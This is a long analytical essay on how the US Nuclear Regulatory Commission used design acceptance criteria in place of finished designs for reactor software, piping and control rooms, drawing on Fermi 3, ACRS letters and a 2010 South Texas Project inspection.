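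The inspector mostly reviews documents. The license defines an inspection to include reviews of design documents, test results and purchase records. Under the Standard Review Plan, the staff confirms compliance with DAC through a series of audits. The NRC's current inspection procedure for digital safety systems bases acceptance on findings that the owner had acceptable plans, that people carried them out, and that the process produced acceptable design outputs. The third finding goes beyond the wording of the Fermi 3 criterion because an inspector has to look at the specification itself. But an inspector who examines a sample of a long specification can miss an error in the rest, and may not notice something the engineers left out.

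Two of the license's definitions strengthen the criterion. An item "exists" only if it is present and meets the design description, so a blank or careless record would not be enough. A "report" must verify that the owner has met the criteria and must refer to the supporting documents. However, the owner or its contractor writes the report, and in this case the report must still verify that people followed the plans. The ACRS called one criterion of this general kind, for a failure analysis, inadequate.

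A dangerous mistake could remain after all of this. Suppose the engineers decide that a water-level reading below the bottom of the instrument's scale means the sensor is broken, and specify that the program should ignore it. That is sensible for a single faulty sensor. But suppose the program also waits briefly before acting on a low reading, to avoid a needless shutdown, and in a rare accident the water falls below the scale during the wait. All four channels would then discard a correct reading at the same moment.

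The reviewers might approve this requirement because it agrees with the system description, whose writers made the same assumption. The reviewers would correctly record that they had followed the plans, and the programmers would implement the specification correctly. At the factory, a tester would feed the program an off-scale reading, see that the program ignored it and mark the test as passed. The owner could meet every criterion for the shutdown software and load fuel. If the software then failed to shut down the reactor, the plant's separate backup protection system might still do so.

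Independent reviewers find many errors, and they find more when someone has written down the requirements and kept track of the versions. Without planned reviews, a mistake like the one in this example would be more likely and harder to trace. But the criterion gives evidence about how carefully people worked, and the NRC has to infer from this that the software is safe. The strength of that inference depends on how often such careful work still leaves dangerous errors, and the license contains no information about that.

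### Pipes and stress limits

Judging a pipe design requires less inference. The Fermi 3 license requires the important piping to comply with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for boilers and pressure vessels, which includes limits on stress. An engineer calculates the forces on a pipe from its weight, internal pressure, thermal expansion and earthquakes, and compares the resulting stresses with the limits. Another engineer using the same method should get nearly the same answer.

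The license's separate section on piping design contains one DAC, for pipe breaks. The designers must assume that pipes fail and analyze the effects, which may include a broken pipe whipping around, spraying nearby equipment, flooding a room or raising its pressure. The criterion is that the reactor can still shut down safely after each failure they analyze. After construction, an ordinary ITAAC requires the owner to compare the finished plant with the analysis and confirm that the restraints, shields and drains are in place. The DAC contains no number, but it requires a result about the plant, not just a report that the analysts followed their plan.

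The license's entry for the steam dryer shows how a numerical limit works. The dryer is a large metal structure above the core that removes water droplets from the steam, and vibration can crack it. This entry is an ordinary ITAAC, and the dryer is not a pipe, but the criterion has the form that Taylor had in mind for piping: an approved method of calculation and a result that the owner must reach. The allowable alternating stress is 93.7 megapascals, and the calculated peak must leave a safety factor of at least 2:

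allowable stress ÷ calculated stress ≥ 2.0

calculated stress ≤ 93.7 ÷ 2.0 = 46.85 megapascals

A dryer with a calculated peak of 40 megapascals passes, with a factor of about 2.3, but one with a peak of 50 fails, with a factor of about 1.9, however well the engineers followed their procedures.

This criterion also begins by requiring that a report exist, so the weakness of the software criteria lies instead in the conclusion their report must support. The dryer report must demonstrate that a stress is below a limit, while the software report must conclude that people followed a plan.

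A stress calculation can also be wrong, for example if engineers underestimate the vibration or overlook a weld. A safety factor of 2 leaves room for some of these errors but not all. Physical structures usually behave similarly under similar loads, so a safety margin covers many small mistakes at once. Software has no obvious equivalent, because a program can respond correctly to a reading of 100 and wrongly to a reading of 101.

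### How many criteria measure the product?

A product criterion is about a property of the plant or its design, such as a stress, a response time or the ability to shut down after a pipe break. A process criterion is about the work, such as whether a plan meets a manual or whether reviewers completed their tasks. By this division, the NRC license for Fermi 3 has the following DAC in its sections on piping, software and human factors:

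| Section of the license | All entries | DAC | Process DAC | Product DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piping design | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Software development | 199 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| Human factors engineering | 13 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 214 | 143 | 142 | 1 |

The 135 software DAC consist of 12 plans and three reviews (of the planning, requirements and design phases) for each of nine groups of projects. Counting each repeated item once, the software section has 15 DAC and the three sections together have 23, of which 22 concern the process. The table leaves out DAC elsewhere in the license, such as those that settle which digital control equipment the owner must qualify to withstand earthquakes, so it does not give a proportion for the whole plant.

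Some entries are hard to classify. The human factors reports must contain parts of the design, including the functions assigned to operators and the display specifications, so an inspector who reads them learns something about the product. They count as process criteria here because the license requires the reports to contain these items and to conclude that the designers followed the plans, but sets no performance standard for the items.

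Of the 64 software entries that are ordinary ITAAC rather than DAC, 27 check that people followed the plans for coding, testing and installation, and the other 37 are tests of the equipment at the factory or the plant. If those tests count as product criteria, although most refer back to the plans for their standards, about 19 percent of all software entries, DAC included, concern the product. All 37 tests come after the design is complete, when a serious error is most expensive to correct.

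None of the software DAC measured the product, and changing technology does not explain why. In his 2008 talk, Jackson gave examples of measurable information that a vendor could supply without choosing a particular computer. The vendor could state the minimum levels of shaking, heat, humidity and electromagnetic interference that the equipment must withstand. It could also state minimum data rates, bandwidths and the precision of the data. Jackson linked both the environmental and the performance figures to existing requirements in IEEE 603, an industry standard for safety systems.

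Numerical limits for speed, precision and earthquake resistance would not require an owner to keep obsolete equipment, because later computers could meet the same limits, probably more easily. An inspector could use them to reject a system that was too slow or too fragile, even if its developers had followed every plan. They would not help with the off-scale water level, because a program can meet all of them and still discard a correct reading.

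## Can acceptance criteria stand in for a finished design?

The case for DAC depends on what the NRC can know about a design that does not exist yet. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. For some parts of a plant, a vendor cannot sensibly finish the design before certification, because the technology is changing or the necessary data do not exist.
2. The NRC can write criteria for those parts that are clear enough for an inspector to tell whether a later design meets them.
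3. Any design that meets the criteria would leave the staff's safety conclusion unchanged.
4. The owner may not load fuel until it has met the criteria.

Therefore, the NRC can reach a final safety conclusion at certification without seeing the finished design.

Part 52 requires the owner to meet the criteria before loading fuel. But the criteria can stand in for a finished design only if every design that meets them is safe enough. That claim is much harder to defend, because it covers even designs that nobody has thought of. In the Fermi 3 example, a design with four channels that discard an off-scale water level meets the criteria but is not safe.

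Reviewers of finished designs also miss errors, so the practical test is whether a dangerous mistake is much more likely to go undetected with acceptance criteria than with an ordinary design review.

### The legal tension

The commissioners had already directed that ITAAC were "not to be used to reach a final conclusion" on a safety question about the design (Chilk, 1991, *SECY-90-377*). But DAC are ITAAC that take the place of missing parts of the design. If the NRC cannot tell whether the protection software is safe until the owner meets the DAC, it is using ITAAC for the purpose the commissioners ruled out.

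The staff answered that it decides at certification whether every design that meets the criteria would be safe, then checks during construction whether the owner's design meets them. On this view, only the first is a safety question, and the NRC answers it at the proper time. Taylor wrote that the staff could make its final determination "subject only to satisfactory design implementation and verification" through ITAAC. The NRC's general counsel had no legal objection to his paper. The staff was still giving this answer 17 years later, when *Design Acceptance Criteria Task Working Group Overview* (Fredette, 2009) condensed it to "Quality Process + ITAAC".

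Section 52.54, in the copy published by FindLaw, gives this answer some support. It requires ITAAC sufficient to give reasonable assurance that the plant conforms to its certification, the Atomic Energy Act and the NRC's regulations. The criteria are part of the certification, so checking the plant against them is checking that it conforms to the certification.

Acceptance criteria can stand in for a finished design only if an inspector can check the design against them without reassessing its safety. For piping, an engineer can compare a calculated stress with a limit. But to decide whether an analysis of software failures is good enough, an inspector must consider how the reactor might fail to shut down, which is a question about the design's safety.

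The Commission expected some findings before operation to require judgment. In its 1989 explanation of Part 52, which the ACRS quoted in August 2010, it declined to assume that they would all be "cut-and-dried". This helps the staff, because it means an acceptance criterion can lawfully call for judgment, but it also makes it less plausible that certification had closed every safety question. The ACRS thought DAC moved some of the uncertainty to a later stage. In its *Response to the October 7, 2010, EDO Letter* (2010), the committee compared closing DAC to the final review of a complete design under Part 50, before the NRC issued an operating license. If that comparison is right, DAC had brought back for software the late design review that Part 52 was supposed to end.

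The staff's legal position is coherent, but it depends on a technical claim about the criteria that lawyers could not check.

### Was the technology changing too fast?

In its letter of October 16, 1992, the ACRS wrote that the argument for leaving the designs unfinished because technology was changing rapidly was "being overplayed by both the staff and GE". General Electric's criteria for software described a design process instead of a design, and the company that applied for or held the license would have to carry out that process. The same was true of the control room. The ACRS predicted extensive negotiations between that company and the staff. It thought so much unfinished work would reduce the value of a certified design and was contrary to the spirit of Part 52.

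The committee objected to the extent of the practice, not to the practice itself. In the same letter, it concluded that the control room criteria would provide an acceptable basis for the staff's safety determination after some changes, but that the software criteria only had the potential to do so. The staff's draft evaluation of the digital controls still had five open items and 19 items awaiting confirmation. General Electric had also just revised the software criteria, and the committee reviewed the new version before the staff did.

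The ACRS explained its doubts more fully almost 18 years later, in a letter of August 2010. It wrote that the logic and hierarchy of digital control systems were well established, and that a designer could specify what the system had to do and show that it followed the essential design principles, whatever electronic parts it used. For example, a rule that no channel may wait for a message from another applies equally to a processor from 1992 and one from 2010.

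The NRC staff's *Response to Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (2010) defended the need for flexibility. Unlike much of the plant, digital equipment may change while the certification is in force and again while the plant operates. The NRC therefore fixed the safety functions and limiting conditions at certification and let the implementation change. Most of the open criteria concerned developing hardware and software that owners would probably buy after getting their licenses.

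Changing technology is a good reason to leave the choice of processor open, but a weaker reason to leave open how the channels exchange data or which equipment they share. The committee accepted that block diagrams could not settle everything. For instance, the NRC has to confirm in the final design whether communication between channels compromises their independence. So changing technology justified leaving out some of the design, but probably not as much as the vendors did.

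### Were the criteria clear enough?

The ACRS had made its support conditional on "technically unambiguous" criteria. In its *Interim Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria* (June 1992), the committee judged that the criteria for radiation protection and piping stresses could work with some rewording. But it could not yet give an opinion on the criteria for the control room or digital controls. The digital control criteria did not appear to cover the hardware, or how the hardware and software would work together. The staff replied that the program for verifying and validating the system would cover both.

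The committee also worried that mistakes made before certification could carry over into the criteria. General Electric was using its probabilistic risk assessment to help choose the minimum alarms, displays and controls. The committee thought the assessment had several shortcomings, so an operator action wrongly treated as unimportant might not get a display.

The ACRS was generally satisfied by January 1994, but its *Final Report on the Use of the Design Acceptance Criteria Process* (1994) contains a serious reservation about digital controls. The committee commended the staff's model for reviewing the control room design process, which included acceptance criteria. For digital controls, however, the staff had no "identifiable set of criteria" that a system had to meet, and relied on what the committee called a menagerie of regulations, guides and industry standards. Most of these predated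 any significant use of digital technology in reactor safety systems, only a few were relevant to many of the staff's concerns, and several were obsolescent or obsolete.

The committee's approval is weaker evidence for the digital criteria than for the other three sets, because the committee accepted General Electric's development process even though the staff had no settled standard for judging what the process would produce.

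Harold Lewis, who favored functional requirements and audits, wrote in comments added to the October 1992 ACRS letter that DAC suited a mature industry, but only in areas where the staff itself had enough experience and expertise. He also objected that the staff was negotiating with the industry over both the requirements and the applicants' programs for meeting them, and warned that this could compromise the NRC's independence. A vendor in such negotiations has an interest in criteria that will be easy to satisfy later.

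By 2010, the NRC had certified four designs and was reviewing five more. The ACRS still found many of the digital criteria ambiguous. It wrote that no vendor's design control document had criteria detailed and clear enough for an inspector to confirm conformance by simple inspection.

### A report that concludes success

The committee illustrated this with a failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a system's parts, work out how each can fail, and trace how each failure would affect the rest of the system. The relevant criterion concerned the equipment platforms of a reactor's protection system. The analysis was supposed to validate the diverse protection system, the backup that uses different technology.

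To meet the criterion, the owner needed a report concluding that the analysis had been completed successfully. The criterion set no standard for reviewing the analysis, and the ACRS called the criterion inadequate.

A poor analysis would pass in the following hypothetical case. Suppose the main system has four channels and the backup uses a different make of processor, but both systems read their sensors through input modules that come from the same supplier and run the same software. The analysts consider each channel separately and assume that the input modules work.

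| Failure | Result in the poor analysis | Result in the plant |
|---|---|---|
| One water-level sensor sticks | Three channels respond and the reactor shuts down | The reactor shuts down |
| One processor stops | Three channels respond and the reactor shuts down | The reactor shuts down |
| A software error freezes the input modules in all four channels | Not considered | The main system does not respond |
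| The same error freezes the input modules in the main system and the backup | Not considered | Neither system responds |

Every failure the analysts considered ends in a safe shutdown. They send the owner a report concluding that they have successfully completed the analysis. The inspector confirms that the report exists and reaches the required conclusion, so the owner has met the criterion. An inspector who noticed that the analysts had missed some failures could object, but not on the basis of the criterion's wording.

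The wording is also weak because "successfully completed" could describe the analysis rather than the system. Engineers could analyze the system well, find that one fault disables both the main system and the backup, and truthfully report that they had successfully completed the analysis.

A stronger criterion might read as follows. This draft is an illustration and does not come from any NRC document.

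> A report exists and demonstrates all of the following for the final design of the protection system and its backup: (1) The analysis covers every hardware module, software component and data link in the approved drawings and parts lists. (2) For each item, the analysts consider missing, frozen, late, and wrong but believable outputs, taking each failure first in one channel and then in every place where either system uses the same item. (3) With any one of these failures present, the main system or the backup still performs every required safety function within the time the plant's accident analysis allows. (4) Engineers who did not work on the design or the original analysis repeat the analysis for 40 items the NRC selects. If they find an omitted failure that defeats a safety function, the owner corrects the design, redoes the analysis and repeats this check with new items.

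The poor analysis would fail because the analysts never considered that the outputs of all the input modules could freeze at once. A thorough analysis of the same equipment would also fail, because neither system would shut down the reactor. The owner would have to change the design.

The independent check would be more likely to catch widespread carelessness than a single oversight. If the system has 400 items and the analysts mishandled 20 of them, a random sample of 40 has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one of the 20. If they mishandled only one, the chance is 10 percent. The list of four kinds of failure could also be incomplete. The committee pointed out that an inspector would still need expertise in this kind of analysis, and keen judgment, to know whether the engineers had done it properly.

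The stronger criterion gives much better reason to believe that a compliant design is safe, and the NRC could have written something like it before the equipment existed. But the owner could satisfy it only with final drawings, so a failure shared by the main system and the backup might not be discovered until the owner had bought the equipment and built much of the plant.

### What a missing design hides

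The failure analysis worked badly in this example because the two systems shared a component. In many dangerous interactions, each system meets its own criteria but the combination behaves in a way no one expected. At the March 1992 meeting, Selin explained the concern by extending Lewis's comparison with aircraft. According to the NRC transcript, he took Michelson to be asking where the hydraulic controls ran, to make sure that one failure would not disable the second and third sets. A reviewer would need a drawing of all three sets to answer that question, because a separate specification for each would not be enough.

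The ACRS had a similar difficulty with pipes in June 1992. It accepted criteria for calculating stresses, but without more of the layout, it could not see how the staff would reach a final conclusion about what a burst pipe would do to nearby equipment or how much pressure would build up in a room. General Electric and the staff had agreed to deal with these effects separately in Tier 1.

Digital controls have many more such connections. By 2010, designs were highly integrated, probably more so than people had imagined 20 years earlier, and the systems affected nearly all plant equipment. The ACRS warned that unanticipated failures could confuse the operators and lead them to put the plant into a condition nobody had analyzed. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs and 50 systems form 1,225, not counting interactions among three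 or more.

Engineers' methods for finding such problems require a design to analyze. In fault tree analysis, an engineer starts with an unwanted event, such as a failure to shut down, and works backward through the combinations of faults that could cause it. A component shared by the main system and the backup can account for most of the calculated probability of that event, as a cause shared by four channels does, but the engineer can include the component only after designers have chosen it. Until then, the engineer assumes that the two systems are independent.

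The ACRS drew on the history of the Reactor Safety Study, the NRC's 1975 assessment of accident risks. Engineers from the aerospace industry brought fault tree analysis to that project. In their experience, the method always exposed many weaknesses, so the high reliability of the nuclear plants' systems surprised them. The committee attributed this reliability to good design, rigorous analysis of single failures and careful review by the staff, and added that these techniques work only for complete designs.

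This is a recollection, not a controlled comparison, and the plants in the study had much simpler control systems, so it does not show that a plant licensed with DAC would be less reliable. But it weakens an argument based on the industry's good record, because that record resulted partly from the staff's review of the kind of detail that DAC left out.

Chester Siess saw an advantage in leaving the details out. If operators discovered a harmful interaction in a completely certified design, the NRC would need a lengthy process to change it. With DAC, he argued, the staff could tell the owner that it had not implemented the criteria properly and have it correct the implementation. In the NRC transcript, Selin and Carroll replied that the criteria would also be part of the rule. Siess's approach would therefore help only if the faulty design had violated the criteria; otherwise, the NRC would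 have to change them.

### What process evidence can show

Because the software DAC at Fermi 3 concern only process, the argument for them depends on careful work producing safe software. The ACRS thought process was important for consistent quality. A skilled designer might produce a good system without a formal process, but would often leave holes in the details. But the committee also wrote that process "does not guarantee success", and that only an evaluation of the complete design could reveal the possible interactions and failures.

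The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies and unrelated to the NRC, reached a similar view in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). Its committee concluded that software quality assurance usually monitored whether people followed a process, not the quality of the product. There were no generally accepted criteria for evaluating safety software, so evaluators checked compliance with standards and guidelines instead. The committee recommended that the NRC write its own guidelines around acceptance criteria, without prescribing particular solutions.

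Its report also notes that engineers make errors more often in the early phases of a software project than in coding. The DAC at Fermi 3 cover those early phases but check only that engineers followed their plans. The NRC would therefore have the least direct evidence about the phases in which engineers are most likely to make a serious mistake.

The Council's committee also recommended something closer to a product criterion. It wanted engineers to write system requirements in a language precise enough that people could analyze them for consistency, completeness and application-specific properties. For a protection system, one such property might be that no sequence of falling water levels can leave all four channels without a shutdown signal. Engineers could check the specification for this property before anyone wrote the program. Unlike a record that they had followed their plans, this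 check could expose the error in the off-scale water-level example. The NRC could also write the property into a criterion years before anyone chose a computer, though the criterion would cover only the dangers that someone had thought to specify.

Michelson's objection came from experience with older plants. He told the commissioners that roughly the same wording had existed for 20 years and that the industry had still done "some lousy jobs". Owners had chipped out concrete and moved pipes and walls because nobody had analyzed the layouts early enough. According to the NRC transcript, he thought reviewers could catch many problems in drawings, although some would become visible only in the finished plant.

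### Reading the criteria in context

The staff had two good replies to these criticisms. One was that the plant would not depend on the main protection software alone. In May 2010, the staff told an ACRS subcommittee that it was hard to conclude that any digital system was free of flaws. The NRC therefore required both a high-quality design and a diverse, independent and reliable backup protection system. If the backup works, less depends on the software criteria.

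The ACRS acknowledged this approach but found it difficult to assure even an adequate design while substantial DAC remained open. For example, the failure analysis was meant to validate the backup, so a report that reached the required conclusion could have served as the evidence that the backup would work if the main system failed.

The other reply was that critics were reading the criteria in isolation. In its October 2010 response letter, the NRC staff conceded that DAC for digital systems "may appear insufficient" on their own, but argued that they were sufficient together with everything else it had used to make its safety finding. That included the design control document, the technical reports it refers to, and the vendor's topical reports, which describe a method or product for the staff to approve in advance.

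A one-line criterion may look empty to someone who has not read the manual or method behind it. The failure analysis, for example, had to follow a published NRC method for analyzing diversity in protection systems. An inspector who knew that method could object to an analysis that ignored failures shared by several channels. The supporting documents therefore rule out some of the unsafe designs that the criterion would allow on its own.

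Acceptance criteria can stand in for a finished design only if the inspector can find the right documents and knows which parts the staff relied on. In its November answer, the ACRS wrote that people had to be able to trace each criterion to the specific information behind the safety finding, and that someone had to demonstrate that they could. Suppose the staff had accepted the backup because a topical report described its input modules as different from those in the main system. If the criterion referred the inspector to that statement, he or she could check it against the parts lists and discover that the two systems shared modules. Without that link, the inspector might never learn that the safety finding depended on the modules being different.

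The NRC staff maintained that it could make a safety finding with DAC and less design detail for the certified designs and some of those under review. But it conceded that it would need a more complete design for those that were highly interconnected and relied on software to protect redundant components, and that DAC might then be unnecessary. It warned that such designs could require more resources from applicants, owners and the agency.

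For these designs, the staff had in effect stopped claiming that criteria could support the same safety conclusion as a finished design. The ACRS replied that applying this idea systematically would alleviate one of its major concerns. They still differed over how many designs it covered, because the staff presented highly interconnected systems as a particular group, while the committee had described the digital systems of new reactors in general as highly integrated. If the committee was right, the NRC would need a more complete design for most new digital control systems, where vendors had argued most strongly for leaving the design unfinished.

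## Who decides that the criteria have been met, and when?

An owner must meet every DAC before loading fuel, but Part 52 does not specify how much earlier. Fredette's undated slides for the NRC's Office of New Reactors, *Digital I&C Design Acceptance Criteria (DAC) Implementation*, listed three ways to close the DAC. The vendor could amend its certification, the utility could supply the missing design with its license application, or the owner could supply it after receiving the license. The choice affected who examined the design, what opponents could contest and how much a failure would cost.

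| Route | Who examines the completed design | What the public can contest | What a failure would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the certification | Licensing staff and the ACRS, before the Commission votes on the rule | The design, through comments on the proposed rule | Redesign on paper, and delay for every utility waiting to use the design |
| Combined license review | Licensing staff and the ACRS, before the NRC issues the license | The design, in the license hearing | Redesign on paper, and a later start to construction |
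| After the license, before fuel load | Inspectors and technical staff, before the Commission's fuel-load finding | Whether the plant meets its criteria, in a hearing before operation | New equipment or software, and possibly a finished plant standing idle |

Amending the certification would settle once, for every later buyer, whether the criteria have been met, but the vendor would have to pay for a complete control system before knowing whether anyone will order the plant. When the NRC proposed to certify the System 80+ in 1995, the public could request an informal hearing before a licensing board, but no one did.

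If the utility closes the criteria during the license review, it is at least doing so for a particular plant. Under Subpart C of Part 52 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the application goes through a hearing and to the ACRS. Fredette was concerned about staffing, because license applications were following the certifications so closely that the same reviewers would have to handle both.

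On the third route, the NRC issues the license with DAC still open, and the staff inspects the design as the owner completes the design work. Mistakes are much more expensive to correct by then. Suppose an owner has borrowed $10 billion at 6 percent interest to build a plant. If the plant is otherwise finished, each month spent correcting the protection software costs $50 million in interest, plus the cost of engineers and replacement power.

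Fredette recommended that applicants submit topical reports, whichever route they chose. The staff could review a report as soon as it was ready, and an owner could then incorporate the approved report instead of facing an inspection and its possible findings. One advantage he listed was that this put DAC "back into licensing space" and reduced the dependence on inspection. At least some of the staff therefore thought it was better to judge an unfinished design in a licensing review than in an inspection.

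### The hearing before operation

Late closure also created a legal risk. In SECY-92-053, Taylor warned that DAC could make people more likely to request a hearing after construction, and could widen the hearing if one took place. Even if the staff and the owner agreed during construction that the plant had met a criterion, including one the owner was supposed to meet early on, opponents could still dispute it just before operation.

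Early agreement with the staff therefore gave the owner little legal protection. Suppose the staff accepts the plans for the shutdown software in the first year of construction, and five years later a hearing ends in a decision that one plan never complied. By then, engineers have written the specification, code and tests under that plan and may have to repeat much of the work.

The 1989 rule limited hearings on ordinary ITAAC. According to an NRC summary of the final rule, opponents could not obtain a hearing on an issue that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from formal hearings, which includes decisions that rest solely on inspections, tests or elections. A decision based on the measured flow from a pump fits that exemption well. Opponents can more easily argue that a hearing is needed on whether a failure analysis was adequate or whether a software plan complied with a manual.

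But a wider hearing would not necessarily have let the public challenge the safety of the software directly, even though it meant more possible disputes for owners. At Fermi 3, an opponent who discovered that all four channels discarded an off-scale water level would have to link that mistake to a departure from the software plans. If the engineers had followed the plans, the opponent could only petition against the license terms.

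### Past the license stage

In 1992, Taylor accepted that some of the design would wait until after licensing, so that each plant could use the most recent equipment. By 2007, the NRC staff was recommending that applicants finish these parts of the design before licensing. The recommendation appeared in *Information Needed for a Combined License Application Referencing a Certified Design*, a chapter in that year's edition of Regulatory Guide 1.206. The chapter explained that the regulations did not require applicants to do so, because DAC were associated with ITAAC. It was written for designs certified without DAC, although it noted that every design certified up to that time had used them.

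The staff hoped most of the work would follow this recommendation. In *Digital I&C DAC Topical Report Approach*, Ashcraft proposed that applicants submit a topical report at the end of each software phase and make supporting documents available for audit. He thought the first plant of each design would probably get its license with planning and requirements complete but some DAC still open. He expected later plants to have only a few open criteria, for features unique to them. He also warned that scheduling problems would become more likely the later applicants submitted their closure documents and the earlier they pressed for a license.

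On November 5, 2010, the ACRS (2010) told the commissioners that it had expected owners would generally close DAC by the time they received their licenses. The committee thought applicants could have eliminated many of the digital criteria by then, but they planned to leave most of them until later. It concluded that there were "more DAC than necessary".

The NRC staff agreed in its *Response to Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Letter* (October 7, 2010) that owners should close DAC as early as possible, but noted that the regulations allowed them to wait. Most of the open criteria concerned hardware and software for systems with long lead times, which owners would probably buy after licensing.

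This is a good explanation of why the owners would not have finished software by then, because a utility that may never build the plant has little reason to order a control system that takes years to develop. It is a weaker explanation for leaving the connections between the system's channels unsettled. The staff had recommended early closure but had not required it, and the applicants' incentives favored delay.

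The same letter described the Commission's policy on DAC, and the staff's implementation of it, as consistent for nearly 20 years. The definition of DAC was consistent, but the staff's position on when to complete them changed. In 1992 the staff presented completion after licensing as an advantage for some technologies, and by 2007 it was advising applicants to complete DAC before licensing.

### A procedure tied to the software phases

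The NRC also had to work out how to inspect DAC that remained open. The first case was the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant whose operator wanted to add two ABWRs as Units 3 and 4. In *Issues Identified in the Acceptance Review of the STP COL Application*, the NRC had faulted the application because it proposed changes to the digital controls without a plan and schedule for carrying out the DAC. Fredette's *Digital I&C DAC Inspection Development Status* (2010) reports that the project asked the NRC in June 2009 to review some of its early work on the DAC.

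The staff formed a task working group that autumn, with members from inspection, licensing and the technical branches. In a November 2009 presentation, Fredette listed the questions the group had to answer, including how much to inspect, which attributes mattered and what it meant to inspect a plant that did not yet have a license. He also listed "Avoidance of another design review!!" as a challenge, which was consistent with the staff's position that it had already made the safety decision at certification. But an inspector who avoids reviewing the design may miss errors that certification could not have revealed.

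Under the group's arrangement, the NRC's regional construction inspection office in Atlanta led the inspections, and technical specialists carried them out. Experts in digital controls therefore stayed involved after licensing. In its October letter, the staff agreed with the ACRS that closure required expert judgment.

Some evidence supported using the same people throughout. In September 2010, the ACRS had reported on a different inspection for South Texas, which covered the project's analysis of an aircraft striking the plant. The committee thought the inspection was thorough, and significantly better because the same skilled people had also reviewed the application.

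The draft procedure for digital controls had six appendices, one for each stage from planning to installation. Inspectors would schedule each visit around the developer's completion of a stage. They would examine samples of the work, check how the team moved from one stage to the next, and trace requirements through the design and into the tests. The procedure emphasized planning and requirements most, and recommended a larger sample of the planning documents because the plans governed all later work.

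Inspecting in stages can make an inspection seem more complete than it is, because inspectors finish the procedure when they have examined the planned sample. The draft procedure did not require them to inspect every stage at every plant, and it still had no estimate of the staff time involved.

The working group was also preparing procedures for piping and human factors. After the trial, it intended to work with the industry to add a DAC closure method to NEI 08-01, the industry's guide to closing ITAAC, which the NRC endorses in Regulatory Guide 1.215.

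### The trial at South Texas

Five inspectors visited Westinghouse's offices in Cranberry Township, Pennsylvania, from June 21 to 25, 2010. Three were construction inspectors from the regional office, and two were specialists in instrumentation or digital electronics. Lesser (2010) reported the results on July 30 in *South Texas Project Electric Generating Plant Units 3 & 4*.

The inspection covered plans for two systems. One would shut down the reactor and monitor neutrons, using Toshiba chips whose logic cannot be changed once it is set. The other would control the emergency safety equipment, using Westinghouse's Common Q computer platform. The inspectors interviewed staff and compared the project's documents with four DAC from the ABWR certification, on software quality assurance, software management, configuration management, and verification and validation.

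They reported no findings on quality assurance or on verification and validation. In the other two areas, they found four omissions:

| Plan | What the DAC required | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Software management | Define the procedures for developing software | The information was in a separate development plan |
| Software management | Require a safety analysis of the integration test results | No such requirement |
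| Configuration management | Define how to qualify commercial software for safety use | The plan did not address it |
| Configuration management | Define how to track error rates during development | The plan did not address it |

The first omission was mostly about where the procedures were documented, since the project had described them in another document. The inspectors still concluded that the project had not met the criterion, which required the information to be in the management plan. The other three omissions were more important. For instance, without a safety analysis of the integration tests, engineers could record that two components had failed to work together without considering how the failure would affect the reactor.

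The inspectors concluded that the omissions prevented the project from resolving the DAC concerned, but the report's summary listed no "findings of significance". The project did not have a license yet, so the DAC were not binding NRC requirements, although the project's own application and quality program required its software work to conform to them. The inspectors therefore combined the four omissions into one unresolved item, pending a further inspection of whether the project was including its design requirements in its documents and making its suppliers meet them. The project entered the omissions in its system for correcting problems.

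The trial is good evidence that inspectors can enforce a specific process criterion. The ABWR certification listed what each plan had to contain, so the inspectors could point to missing items, but the Fermi 3 license refers to the vendor's manuals for much of that content. The inspectors also found the omissions early, when the project could correct its plans by rewriting a few pages. If they had found them near fuel load, the project might have had to repeat tests.

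The trial did not show whether inspectors could recognize an unsafe design, because they were examining plans for software, whereas the errors that most worried the ACRS would appear in the requirements, the design or the interactions between finished systems. In October, the staff wrote that a team of inspectors and technical experts had "yielded optimum inspection results". This one inspection showed that the arrangement was workable, but there was no comparison to show that it was optimal.

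The applicant also wanted proprietary treatment for the material that the inspectors had examined. The public could read the NRC's report and learn which items were missing, but might not be able to judge the rest of the plans. That would seriously hinder anyone who later tried to show in a hearing that the plant had not met a process criterion.

Fredette's March 2010 schedule included a second inspection, tentatively in November, to examine how the project had applied its general plans to a selected control platform. This inspection would be closer to the product but still part of the planning phase.

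### Should the advisers check the result?

In August 2010, the ACRS recommended that NRC experts close DAC and that the committee assess closure independently. It also wanted the staff to apply a consistent scope and depth of review, whether the owner closed them before or after licensing. The staff accepted almost all of this, but not the committee's role in assessing closure.

The staff offered to discuss its inspection strategy with the committee and to let the committee review the procedures and assess their first use. It asked the committee to consider this instead of reviewing every later DAC inspection. The staff argued that its offer fitted the committee's historical role in licensing, and that an independent review of closure would depart from the committee's usual practice. If the Commission wanted such a review, the staff would have to determine when it would take place and how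 it would relate to the fuel-load finding.

The committee's chairman replied on November 9 in *Response to the October 7, 2010, EDO Letter* (Abdel-Khalik, 2010), asking for independent assessment through "at least the first few applications". He expected the NRC to change the process considerably during the pilot, so the second application would be the first trial of the finished version. The committee would report on each application it observed and consider whether it needed to stay involved. It did not want to review the ordinary ITAAC that confirm the delivered equipment.

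The committee was asking to review a few inspections before a decision on whether to continue, while the staff had argued against it reviewing all future inspections. The disagreement was therefore smaller than the staff's letter suggested. The committee's argument about the pilot was also persuasive. The first use at South Texas had covered only planning documents, so reviewing that inspection alone would not have shown the committee how the staff judged a completed design.

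The staff was reasonably concerned about adding another review late in construction, when delays are expensive, but it could have reduced that problem by having the committee examine each phase as the owner completed it. The underlying dispute was whether closure was an inspection against settled criteria, which the staff could do as it did other inspections, or the final review of a design, as Abdel-Khalik argued. If it was a design review, the committee had good grounds for a role, because it would have reported on the design during the license review had the design been complete then.

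The commissioners had heard from both the committee and the staff on November 5 but did not rule on the matter. In her November 16 memorandum about the meeting, Annette Vietti-Cook, the Commission's secretary, recorded no requirements for staff action.

Borchardt (2010), the head of the staff, replied to the committee on December 10 in *Response to the October 7, 2010, Executive Director of Operations Letter*. He acknowledged the disagreement and promised briefings, starting in 2011, on the procedures, their first use and the work at South Texas. He thought those discussions should come before any decision on how far the committee would assess the staff's inspections, so the exchange ended without giving the committee the continuing role it had requested. South Texas did not settle the question either, because its two planned reactors were never built and so never reached a fuel-load finding.

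## What happened to the designs certified with these criteria?

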